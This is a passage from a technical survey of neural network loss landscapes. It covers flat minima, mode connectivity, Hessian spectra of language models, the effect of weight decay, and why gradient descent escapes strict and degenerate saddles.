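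These counts of pieces don't measure how much of the space leads to each piece during training, but training results are consistent with them. Şimşek and colleagues generated targets with a four-unit network and trained wider networks on them from 50 random starts. Five-unit networks reached a global minimum from only some of the starts, while 45-unit networks reached one every time. Extra width also changes training in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the saddles.

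The pieces that come from spare and duplicated units can also be larger than Cooper's formula predicts. Suppose a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and no biases, and so 1,100 weights, is trained on 200 examples whose targets come from a four-unit network. Her formula gives dimension 900. But four units are enough to fit the targets, so the other 96 can have zero output weights and arbitrary input weights, which makes a piece of dimension 960. This doesn't contradict her theorem, because such targets are exceptional, and a small random change to them eliminates the piece. The flatness of the minima therefore depends on the number of weights, the number of examples and whether a simpler network could have produced the data.

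### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Experiments on connected minima began in earnest in 2018, when Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. reported curved paths of low loss between separately trained image classifiers. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a well-trained setting of the weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes from such results that "local optima" is a misnomer for these solutions.

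The original evidence for connected minima was weaker than it looked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) reran both methods in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*. A bug in the training script of Garipov and colleagues had restricted their method to solutions that were already close together. In four runs, the method of Draxler and colleagues gave paths whose highest training loss was between 0.5 and 1.5. On that task, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 and a well-trained one about 0.01, so these paths crossed substantial barriers.

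Tian and colleagues' own method does connect independently trained networks. It moves the weights of one layer slightly towards the target network, rescales them to restore their original spread, and trains for a few steps to bring the loss back down. It repeats this until the layer matches the target's, then moves on to the next. The rescaling matters because averaging two unrelated networks shrinks the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the loss along a path between two ResNet-18 networks never exceeded 0.006. The method also worked on several newer architectures and on networks trained with different settings.

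*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the method to networks that add two numbers modulo 97. In ten repetitions, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy stayed above 99.85%. The paper conjectures that all weights with a loss below that level form one connected region. Ten successful paths make this plausible but do not rule out a separate region that training never reaches.

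Requiring low loss along a straight line between two networks is a much stricter test. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) recounts that straight lines typically cross regions of high loss, but often don't once the units of one network are reordered to best match the other's. The high loss therefore comes partly from the arbitrary ordering of the units. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) likewise relates the connectedness of the minima to the symmetries of the loss, under certain conditions.

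Theory supports connectedness in very wide networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes Nguyen's proof for deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU. With enough overparameterisation, the weights whose loss lies below any given level form one connected, unbounded set. With less overparameterisation, minima may still be separate. Şimşek and colleagues cite an overparameterised ReLU network with one hidden layer whose global minima are separate for a particular finite data set.

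### Curvature near zero, and the 2017 saddle claim

Theoretical results concern exact minima, but real training stops at some point of low loss, where researchers can measure the Hessian. Huang and Deng summarise the usual finding, which is that the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk close to zero.

Hessian eigenvalues that are close to zero may not be exactly zero. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the eigenvalues of trained networks approximately follow a power law, declining smoothly from the largest to the smallest. This decline has no gap separating flat directions from curved ones, so the number of eigenvalues counted as zero depends on the chosen threshold. For one class of deep linear networks, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives a bulk of small but positive eigenvalues as well as a group that is exactly zero.

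*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) explains the bulk of the Hessian spectrum by starting from a nearby configuration that is more symmetric than the real one. Changing the architecture or data distribution, for instance, can reveal this configuration. Its Hessian has many zero eigenvalues and many repeated ones. Returning to the real configuration breaks the symmetry and spreads these eigenvalues into the observed bulk and outliers. On this account, a near-zero eigenvalue can come from one that is exactly zero in the symmetric configuration.

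Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017) argued in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?* that successful networks end training at degenerate saddles rather than minima. They used networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian. Their network for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, had 784 inputs, 25 ReLU units and 10 outputs, or 19,885 weights. After training with momentum, its Hessian had on average 15,877 positive, 2,383 negative and 1,620 zero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, they fed 256 features from a larger trained network into a network with 6,685 weights. After training with Adagrad, which adapts the step size of each weight, its Hessian had 6,242 positive, 272 negative and 170 zero eigenvalues.

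These counts do not establish the claim. Sankar and Balasubramanian stopped training when the error changed little between passes through the data, without checking that the gradient was close to zero. A network can meet that rule while its error is still falling slowly. If the points were critical, their many negative eigenvalues would make them strict saddles.

The zero eigenvalues may also come from pixels that are blank in every image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so some border pixels are always blank, and the weights from those pixels have no effect on the loss. The number 1,625 recurs in the MNIST results across training methods and starting weights. If 65 pixels are always blank, their connections to 25 hidden units account for exactly 1,625 flat directions. Cooper's count cannot explain these directions, because 60,000 images with 10 outputs give far more equations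 than the network has weights.

### Flat places that are not critical

A direct search for critical points, instead of waiting for training to stall, can end at points that are not critical. Many search methods minimise ½|g|², half the squared length of the gradient g, which is zero exactly at the critical points of the loss. The gradient of ½|g|² is Hg, where H is the Hessian, so the search can stall wherever Hg = 0, even if g is not zero.

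Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such places gradient-flat. Along the direction of the gradient, the loss there is a straight slope up to second order. Their two-variable example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The function's only critical point is at (−3, 0). Its second derivative in x, 3x² − 6, is zero at x = √2. The slope at (√2, 0) is still about 3.3, but this is smaller than at any nearby point, so a method that tries to reduce the slope can settle there.

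Frye and colleagues ran a refined version of Newton's method 100 times on a small network that compresses and reconstructs MNIST images. Of these runs, 14% ended at likely critical points, 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. In 99 of the 100 runs, the search passed a point where at least half of the gradient lay in directions of zero curvature.

Two influential studies had reported that critical points with lower loss have fewer negative eigenvalues, which suggested that bad local minima are rare. Frye and colleagues undermined this evidence by obtaining the same pattern from points that were mostly not critical. The likely critical points they found had few negative eigenvalues and the same loss as a network with every weight at zero. The same search worked well on a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, but not on networks with nonlinear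 activations. A small gradient alone is therefore poor evidence of a nearby critical point in an ordinary network.

### Spectra of language models

A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. The Lanczos method avoids storing it by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients. After m multiplications, the method approximates the whole spectrum with m representative values. As a rule of thumb, this resolves eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest.

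That rule comes from *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which reports the most detailed measurement on a language model so far. They trained a transformer with 168 million weights on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used 1,200 multiplications for the measurement. The spectrum often splits into a head, whose size matches the model's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and a power-law tail. In the tail of the Hessian, an eigenvalue ten times further down the ranking is roughly 4.5 times smaller. The clearest part of the tail runs from about the 100,000th eigenvalue to the 10 millionth, so most of the 168 million directions lie beyond it.

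Negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training. In any case, 3 billion tokens impose far more conditions than this model's 168 million weights can satisfy, so Cooper's theorem would not predict a surface of perfect fits. Any exactly flat directions must come from redundancy among the weights.

The loss nevertheless behaved almost quadratically late in training. Meterez and colleagues replaced it partway through with a quadratic approximation that leaves out negative curvature, and continued training on the approximation. When they switched 90% of the way through, the approximation predicted the true decrease in loss to within 10% for at least 8% of the training budget, but when they switched halfway, it stayed that accurate for less than 2%. Third- and higher-order terms therefore had little influence on the loss, at least over these late stretches.

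The spectra measured for much larger models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) measured a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) measured OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion. Both papers used only ten multiplications.

| Measurement | Weights | Multiplications | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, as a share of the largest |
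|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | about 1/1,440,000 |
| *HessFormer* | 70 billion | 10 | about 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | about 1/100 |

Ten values are too few to estimate what share of 120 billion directions is flat, but they can show extremes. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues, which they interpreted as a sign that the model had not memorised the text. They measured the loss on a set of Wikipedia articles, without knowing what data OpenAI had trained the model on. A model need not be at a critical point of a loss it was not trained to minimise, so these eigenvalues do not show that its training ended at a saddle.

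### What weight decay removes

The exact flatness described above may not hold in practice, because practitioners usually train with weight decay. If the penalty differs between weight settings that compute the same function, the surfaces of minima may exist only in the loss without the penalty.

The two-weight network bears this out. Its hyperbola of minima, as mentioned earlier, shrinks to two points under the penalty ε(a² + b²). The reason is that a critical point must then satisfy

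b(ab − 1) + 2εa = 0 and a(ab − 1) + 2εb = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, gives a² = b². The case a = −b leads only to the origin. The case a = b gives a² = 1 − 2ε, which leaves just the two minima.

The old flat direction stays nearly flat, however. With ε = 0.0001, its curvature is about 5,000 times smaller than the curvature across the valley, and its eigenvalue would still fall in the bulk near zero in a measured spectrum. The penalty gives the level valley floor a gentle slope, which training follows slowly.

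Some directions remain exactly flat, such as the rotations of hidden units in a linear network mentioned earlier. With two hidden units, the penalised minima are

(a₁, a₂) = (b₁, b₂) = √(1 − 2ε)·(cos θ, sin θ)

for every angle θ. The penalty reduces a three-dimensional set of minima to a circle, which is the path that joined (1, 1) to (−1, −1) earlier, slightly shrunk. Transformers can have the same freedom. In a standard attention head, the query and key weights affect the scores only through their product, so rotating both together changes neither the output nor the penalty.

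ReLU networks also keep a flat direction when the loss includes a penalty on squared weights. A unit with input weights u and output weight v can be replaced by two units whose weights are √p and √(1 − p) times the originals. The first contributes a share p of the old output and the second a share 1 − p, and the squared weights divide in the same proportions, so every p between 0 and 1 gives the same penalised loss. Splitting a tanh unit raises the penalty because each copy needs the full input weights u, and the copies are no longer at a critical point.

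Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Loss Surface of Deep Linear Networks Viewed Through the Algebraic Geometry Lens* that a generalised form of weight decay removes all the flat minima of deep linear networks. In the example above, penalising the second unit slightly more than the first reduces the circle to two points, with the second unit at zero. Mehta and colleagues also found that deep linear networks with a penalty have local minima that are not global.

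Weight decay also makes measured spectra harder to interpret. On the circle of penalised minima, the penalty contributes a curvature of 2ε along the flat direction and the original loss contributes −2ε. The Hessian of the original loss alone therefore has a negative eigenvalue there, even though the weights are at a minimum of the penalised loss.

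## Why saddle points rarely stop gradient descent

Gradient descent usually brings a network's training loss close to its minimum, even though the loss landscape has many saddles and flat directions. Researchers have given three explanations that involve saddles. Critical points with a high loss may be mostly saddles rather than minima, gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle, and widening a network can turn a bad local minimum (one whose loss is above the global minimum) into a strict saddle. Flat sets of minima also make the last stage of training faster than one would expect for a non-convex loss.

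### Random landscapes have few bad minima

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) brought the first explanation to deep learning in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They drew on results from statistical physics about random Gaussian functions, whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. At a critical point of such a function, the Hessian behaves like a large random symmetric matrix, and its eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution. The lower the loss at the critical point, the further the semicircle shifts toward positive values, until at the global minimum every eigenvalue is positive.

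A critical point far above the global minimum is a local minimum only if all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of variables. As a rough guide, if each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability for 100 variables would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Intuition from one dimension is misleading because a random function of one variable has many local minima and almost surely no saddles.

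Unlike random Gaussian functions, network losses have saddle manifolds by construction. The random landscape has none because a random matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero with probability zero. This first explanation therefore does not involve degeneracy. It is also based on the number of critical points, not on how many starting points lead to each one.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. As predicted, the points they found at higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle and many were close to zero. The team searched for these points with Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction. Where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step, so Newton's method moves towards saddles that gradient descent moves away from.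 Frye and colleagues later found the same pattern in points that were mostly not critical, so the experiment only weakly supports the prediction.

The evidence is firmer for linear networks with one hidden layer, the smallest of which has output abx. Dauphin and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by Baldi and Hornik that these networks have no bad local minima. In nonlinear networks, Fukumizu and Amari's line of critical points can contain bad local minima, and the 2022 *Embedding Principle* paper by Zhang and colleagues cites a proof by Ding, Li and Sun that such minima can exist at any width for almost all nonlinear activations.

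A ReLU network with output b·max(0, ax) has a region of bad minima. With one training example, x = 1 and target 1, every setting with a < 0 gives output 0 and loss ½, and small changes to the weights don't change the loss. Gradient descent that starts there never moves. A network with any number m of such units still has a region where all of them are inactive, but if the input weights have random signs, training starts there with probability only 2⁻ᵐ. So wide networks can have bad minima that rarely affect training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) presents the rarity of bad minima in high dimensions as something researchers believe, not as a theorem.

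### Random starts avoid strict saddles

The abx network shows why gradient descent is unlikely to get stuck at a saddle. Let u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Near the saddle at the origin, the loss is about ½ − ½u² + ½v², so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by about 1 + η and v by about 1 − η. Any nonzero u grows, so gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line u = 0, where a = −b. A line has zero area, so a random start from any continuous distribution misses it with probability one.

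Lee and colleagues proved a general version in 2016 for isolated strict saddles. One step of gradient descent is the map g(w) = w − η∇L(w), whose derivative at a critical point is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian H corresponds to an eigenvalue 1 − ηλ of this derivative, which exceeds 1 if λ is negative. A strict saddle has at least one negative λ, so the map expands distances in at least one direction near it. The centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems then gives a ball around the saddle and a thin set W of dimension at most n − 1, where n is the number of weights. Any path that stays in the ball forever lies in W.

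A path that converges to the saddle eventually stays in the ball, so from some step onwards it lies in W. This means that g maps its starting point into W after finitely many steps. If η < 1/M, where M bounds the absolute value of the Hessian's eigenvalues everywhere, then g has a smooth inverse, which maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. So for each k, the set of points that reach W after k steps has zero volume, and the union of these countably many sets also has zero volume.

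This argument fails for a saddle manifold, which contains uncountably many saddles. Uncountably many sets of zero volume can fill the whole space, just as parallel lines fill a plane. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) extended the argument in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* to saddle manifolds. They noticed that W contains every path that stays in the ball, whichever saddle in the ball the path converges to. One ball therefore accounts for a whole piece of the saddle manifold, and countably many balls are enough to cover all the strict saddles.

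This can be checked in the abcx network, which has lines of saddles. Under gradient flow, a², b² and c² all change at the same rate, so their differences stay constant. A path that ends at the saddle (t, 0, 0), with t positive, must therefore satisfy b² = c² and a² − b² = t² throughout. If b and c are equal and nonzero, the path goes to a perfect fit instead. Only starting points on the curve c = −b, a = √(t² + b²) lead to this saddle. As t varies, these curves fill a wedge of the plane c = −b, which has zero volume in three dimensions.

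The bound M is restrictive because in both small networks the curvature grows without limit as the weights grow. Panageas and Piliouras need the bound only inside a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. Musat and Boumal (2025) remove it in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*. They prove that for almost every step size, gradient descent avoids the strict saddles of any function with continuous second derivatives.

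Their proof needs I − ηH(w) to be invertible only at almost every w. At a fixed w, the determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for only finitely many step sizes. The pairs (w, η) where it vanishes therefore have zero volume, so for almost every fixed η, the determinant vanishes only on a set of w with zero volume. Musat and Boumal extend the result to a form of line search that starts with a large step and shrinks it until the loss falls enough.

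At some step sizes, gradient descent can reach a strict saddle from a large set of starting points. One example is a smooth function of two variables that equals ½(x² − y²) near the origin and ½(x² + y²) at distances greater than 2 from it. With η = 1, gradient descent moves every point beyond that distance to the origin, a strict saddle, in a single step. Almost any small change to η prevents this.

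These theorems do not cover non-strict saddles. On x³, for instance, gradient descent with a small step size converges to the saddle at zero from every small positive starting point. The theorems also do not show that gradient descent converges at all, although there are standard ways to prove this for analytic losses. They do not rule out convergence to a bad minimum either. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists several problems, including matrix completion and phase retrieval, in which all local minima are global and all saddles are strict. For those problems, avoiding strict saddles is enough to reach a global minimum. Deep networks can have both non-global local minima and non-strict saddles.

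### How long an escape can take

Gradient descent usually escapes a single strict saddle quickly, because its distance from the saddle along the escape direction grows exponentially. Du and colleagues consider the function x² − y² with step size ¼, where each step halves x and multiplies y by 3/2. Starting from y = 0.001, gradient descent reaches a distance of 1 in 18 steps. Starting a thousand times closer, from y = 0.000001, takes only 35 steps, so a long delay requires an extremely small starting value of y.

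A sequence of saddles can make the starting value along an escape direction tiny. Suppose that near the first saddle the function is −px² + qy², with q > p > 0, and that y is the escape direction of the next saddle. With step size η, x grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηp per step while y shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηq. So y is tiny when the path leaves the first saddle, and near the second it grows by a factor of only 1 + 2ηp per step. Du and colleagues show that leaving the second saddle takes at least (p + q)/p times as many steps as leaving the first, and the same factor applies at every later saddle.

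They join d such regions into one smooth function of d variables. Gradient descent started at a random point in a cube around the origin then takes a number of steps exponential in d to get near a minimum. Their proof uses p = 1 and q = e, so the bound grows by a factor of about 3.72 with each added variable. By this bound, gradient descent has still not escaped the last saddle after about 136,000 steps for d = 10, or about 69 billion for d = 20. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, shows that escape can be exponentially slow with only two variables.

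Small random perturbations remove the problem. Perturbed gradient descent moves the weights to a random nearby point when the gradient is small, unless it has done so recently. In Du and colleagues' construction, this restores y to a fixed minimum size, so each saddle takes about the same number of steps to escape. In their simulations with 5 and 10 variables, the plain method's delays grew by a constant factor from one saddle to the next, while the perturbed method's delays stayed roughly equal.

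*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for a bounded loss and with suitable settings, perturbed gradient descent finds with high probability a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate at which plain gradient descent finds a small gradient. The number of weights enters only through a logarithm, which matters for networks with billions of them. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for stochastic gradients, with a rate of about 1/ε⁴.

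The guarantee is weakest near high-order saddles because its definition of success can include saddles with little or no negative curvature. In the abcx network, the most negative curvature at the strict saddle (0.01, 0, 0) is −0.01, so this point counts as a success whenever √(ρε) is at least 0.01. The origin counts for every ε because its Hessian is zero.

Practitioners seldom add perturbations deliberately. Lavie and colleagues credit the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and techniques such as momentum, with getting networks past saddles. Musat and Boumal cite a 2020 proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent avoids strict saddle manifolds. However, guarantees of fast escape generally assume noise in every direction, which batch noise may not provide. In the abx network, a step on any single example changes (a, b) by a multiple of (b, a), which only multiplies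 u = (a + b)/√2 by a factor. The noise therefore cannot move u away from zero, or raise a tiny u to a fixed size in one step. Du and colleagues expect stochastic gradient descent without noise in every direction to take exponential time in the worst case too.

Ordinary training may not encounter such a worst case. The construction by Du and colleagues requires each escape direction to shrink while the path is still near earlier saddles. They also point out that for some problems, such as computing matrix square roots, gradient descent provably stays away from all the saddles.

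### Minima that become saddles in wider networks

Neither the avoidance theorems nor perturbations help at a bad local minimum, but extra width might. As mentioned earlier, some embedding in a wider network turns a minimum into a strict saddle unless a certain part of its Hessian is zero. For half the squared error, the Hessian is

H = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + Σᵢ eᵢ∇²fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the output on example i and eᵢ is the error. The first sum never has a negative eigenvalue. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the part that must be zero is the second sum, S.

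The proof places three copies of all the hidden layers side by side, with no connections between them. The copies have output weights W, W and −W, where W is the original output weights. These sum to W, so the output is unchanged. Let d be a direction in the hidden weights for which dᵀSd = λ ≠ 0.

If λ is positive, moving the first two copies by ½d each and the third by d produces first-order changes in the output proportional to ½, ½ and −1. These cancel, so the first sum contributes nothing. The second sum contributes ¼λ + ¼λ − λ = −½λ, so the loss curves downward. If λ is negative, moving the first copy by d and the second by −d also cancels the first-order changes, and the second sum contributes 2λ, which is negative. A similar step that includes the output weights works when S is nonzero only in the entries linking hidden weights to output weights.

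S is zero at any perfect fit because all the errors are zero. At a bad minimum, S is zero only if the errors cancel in every second derivative of the output or those derivatives are themselves zero. The derivatives are zero, for instance, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose units are all inactive on every example. Splitting those units only produces more inactive units.

Even this minimum may not survive every embedding. Suppose the network has an output bias at its best value, and we add an idle unit with bias 1, zero input weights and zero output weight. The mixed second derivative of the loss in the new unit's output weight and one of its input weights is Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ is the error on example i and xᵢ is the value of that input. If the errors correlate with the input, this mixed derivative is nonzero. Since the second derivative in the input weight alone is zero, the Hessian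 then has a negative eigenvalue. So S = 0 is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum to survive every embedding.

The theorem guarantees that some copy of the narrow network's minimum is a strict saddle, but other copies may still be minima, so it does not rule out bad minima in wide networks. Fukumizu and Amari's line can contain both strict saddles and minima, so training could still settle at a minimum. With several outputs, as noted earlier, all the points from plain splitting are saddles, which strengthens the case for width. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether networks keep gaining new bad minima as they widen.

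### Fast convergence to a manifold of minima

Once training is near a perfect fit, the flatness of the minima is no obstacle to speed. The usual guarantee of fast convergence requires strong convexity, which means positive curvature in every direction and allows only one minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality gives the same rate without that requirement. If the minimal loss is zero, it requires

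½|∇L|² ≥ μL

for some positive constant μ throughout a region. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is small too.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate |∇L|². Since |∇L|² ≥ 2μL, L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2μt) while the path stays in the region. For gradient descent with step size η ≤ 1/M, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ. The inequality |∇L|² ≥ 2μL restricts only how steeply the loss rises away from the set of minima, so that set can be a curve or a surface. Movement along the set does not matter because it leaves the loss unchanged.

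For the abx network, L = ½(ab − 1)² and the gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a). Therefore

|∇L|² = (a² + b²)(ab − 1)² = 2(a² + b²)L,

and the inequality holds with any μ that a² + b² never falls below in the region. On the hyperbola of minima, a² + b² is at least 2, and it equals the nonzero Hessian eigenvalue found earlier. The loss is not convex even near the minima. Halfway between (2, ½) and (½, 2), which both fit perfectly, the loss is about 0.16.

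The inequality fails at the origin for every positive μ, because the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. It also fails at every other saddle, since any critical point where it holds is a global minimum. We can therefore require it only along the path, not everywhere. We can check this in advance because the inequality also limits the path's length to √(2L(0)/μ), where L(0) is the initial loss. Starting from (1.2, 0.9), where the loss is 0.0032, and taking μ = 1, the path can be at most 0.08 long. The start is 1.5 from the origin, so a² + b² stays above 1, which guarantees the exponential rate.

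Near a saddle, the guarantee weakens faster than training slows down. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so from (0.1, 0) the sum a² + b² never falls below 0.01. With μ = 0.01, the bound guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of e by time 50, but the loss falls that far by about time 2.8 because the path moves away from the origin exponentially.

The same calculation works for any network trained on squared error. Let r be the vector of errors on d examples and J the d × n matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the n weights. Then L = ½|r|², the gradient is Jᵀr, and |∇L|² = rᵀJJᵀr. This is at least 2μL, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, and μ is positive exactly when J has rank d. Cooper's perfect fits form a smooth manifold under the same condition, which requires at least as many weights as examples. The overparameterisation that makes the minima degenerate also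 allows fast convergence to them. A language model with far more tokens than weights cannot meet the rank condition.

Other kinds of degeneracy can make the inequality fail even at a minimum. For the loss L = x⁴, ½|∇L|² is 8x² times the loss. The factor 8x² vanishes at the minimum, so the loss falls as 1/t² instead of exponentially. If the target in the abx network is 0, the minima form two crossing lines, and a² + b² is zero where they cross.

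For the abcx network, the factor a²b² + b²c² + a²c² replaces a² + b². It is zero on all three axes of saddles and shrinks much faster towards the origin. With all the weights equal to 0.1, the factor is 0.02 for two weights and 0.0003 for three.

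## Degenerate saddles that slow training down

Gradient descent leaves a strict saddle because displacements along a direction of negative curvature grow exponentially. At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so to first order no displacement grows. The guarantees that gradient descent avoids strict saddles and can escape them quickly both rely on exponential growth, so they do not apply to non-strict saddles.

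Escape then depends on higher-order terms. Suppose the loss falls by csᵏ at distance s from the saddle, with c > 0. Gradient flow moves outward at speed cksᵏ⁻¹, so s grows at a relative rate of cksᵏ⁻². For k = 2 this rate is constant, so s grows exponentially. For k > 2 the rate goes to zero as s does. As Furman and colleagues point out, the time to reach a fixed distance from a small start s₀ then grows as a power of 1/s₀, rather than as log(1/s₀).

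### Chains of two, three and four weights

The two small networks and a third with four weights show how large the difference is. Let all n weights start at the same small positive value ε, with one training example, x = 1 with target 1. By symmetry the weights stay equal, and their common value w follows

dw/dt = wⁿ⁻¹(1 − wⁿ).

While w is small, the bracket is close to 1. With two weights, dw/dt ≈ w, so w grows as εeᵗ and reaches about 1 at time ln(1/ε). With three, dw/dt ≈ w², so 1/w falls at a rate of 1 from 1/ε, and the escape takes about 1/ε. With four, dw/dt ≈ w³, so 1/w² falls at a rate of 2 from 1/ε², and the escape takes about 1/(2ε²).

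| Weights | Order of the saddle at the origin | Escape time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ln(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/ε | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/(2ε²) | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Each entry changes by less than one time unit if the full equation is solved for when the output reaches half its target. With a step size of 0.1, escaping from ε = 0.01 takes about 46, 1,000 and 50,000 steps in the three cases.

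With four weights starting at 0.01, the first doubling of w takes 3,750 of the 5,000 time units, so most of the wait comes at the beginning. With two weights, every doubling takes 0.69 time units.

The delay depends on all the weights being small. If the three-weight network starts at (1, 0.01, 0.01) instead of (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it begins near a strict saddle on the first axis, where the negative curvature is about −1. The output then reaches half its target after about 4.4 time units instead of 99. Standard initialisation schemes similarly avoid much of the delay by making the weights large enough that signals do not shrink from layer to layer.

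Random perturbations help less here than at a strict saddle. In the three-weight network, escape from the origin still takes on the order of 100 time units after a perturbation of size 0.01.

### Using higher derivatives

Anandkumar and Ge designed an algorithm that uses third derivatives to find a descent direction when the first and second derivatives show none. They also proved that extending this to fourth derivatives is computationally hard in general.

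A pth-order local minimum is a critical point that satisfies the bound used earlier to define the order of a saddle. This includes every true local minimum and every saddle of order p or more. A third-order local minimum must have zero gradient, no negative Hessian eigenvalue, and zero third derivative along any direction of zero curvature.

Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of step. One minimises the quadratic approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the cube of the distance moved, which is enough to escape strict saddles. The other uses the third derivatives. It looks for a subspace where the curvature is small compared with the third derivatives, draws random directions there until the third derivative along one is large enough, and moves forwards or backwards along that direction, whichever lowers the loss. Searching only the directions of zero curvature would not be enough,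 because the algorithm may approach a non-strict saddle through points where the curvature is positive in every direction.

If the region of lower loss is bounded, every limit point of this algorithm is a third-order local minimum. The algorithm can therefore detect that the origin of the three-weight network is a saddle, but it can't do so for the four-weight network, where the loss first falls at fourth order. It also requires a lot of computation, since a network with a million weights has 10¹⁸ third derivatives, counting repeats.

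Finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial q, all of whose terms have degree four, is ever negative. Consider

f(x) = q(x) + |x|⁶.

At a critical point a distance t > 0 from the origin in direction u, the slope along u is zero, so 4t³q(u) + 6t⁵ = 0. This gives q(u) = −3t²/2 and f = −t⁶/2. So f is negative at every critical point other than the origin, and no such point exists if q is never negative. If q is negative somewhere, f falls from the origin in proportion to the fourth power of distance, so the origin is not a fourth-order local minimum. An algorithm that finds a fourth-order local minimum therefore returns the origin exactly when q is never negative, which solves the original problem.

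The functions in this proof are hard even though they are smooth and have a global minimum close to the origin. But the theorem is about the worst case over all such functions, and does not show that neural network losses are among the hard ones. In the four-weight network, a descent direction is easy to find, since increasing all the weights together lowers the loss.

### Tree tensor networks

Some functions are easy for a network to represent but hard for it to learn. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some chosen subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Furman and colleagues cite a 1998 theorem by Kearns that no algorithm can efficiently find an unknown subset if it learns only from averages over the data, each known to limited precision. Full-batch gradient descent with limited precision is such an algorithm, because a gradient is an average over examples.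 Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an average computed for one is almost the same for most of the others.

Furman and colleagues asked how this difficulty appears in the loss landscape. They could not use deep linear networks, which compute only linear functions, so they studied a larger class called tree tensor networks. Each node of a tree holds a trainable array of numbers, or tensor, which defines a map that is linear in each input separately, such as multiplication, (x, y) → xy. Each node passes its output to its parent, and the root gives the result. The edges between nodes are called bonds, and a bond's dimension is the length of the vector it carries.

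If the tree is a single path, the tree tensor network is a deep linear network. The abcx network, for example, is a path of three nodes with bonds of dimension 1. When the tree branches, its tensors can act as logic gates. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a tensor of zeros and ones can compute AND or XOR, and a tree of these tensors can compute any Boolean formula that uses each input at most once. These formulas include every parity, so Kearns's hardness result also applies to tree tensor networks.

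Their bad critical points are still all saddles if the weights are minimum-norm, meaning that no other weights with the same output have a smaller sum of squares. Furman and colleagues prove that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss. In the abcx network, minimum-norm weights satisfy a² = b² = c². The origin is the only minimum-norm saddle, because the other points on the axes also give zero output but have a larger sum of squares.

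Gradient flow preserves the minimum-norm property for the same reason it keeps a² − b² constant in the small networks. With weight decay, weights that start without the property approach it exponentially. A small random initialization satisfies it only approximately.

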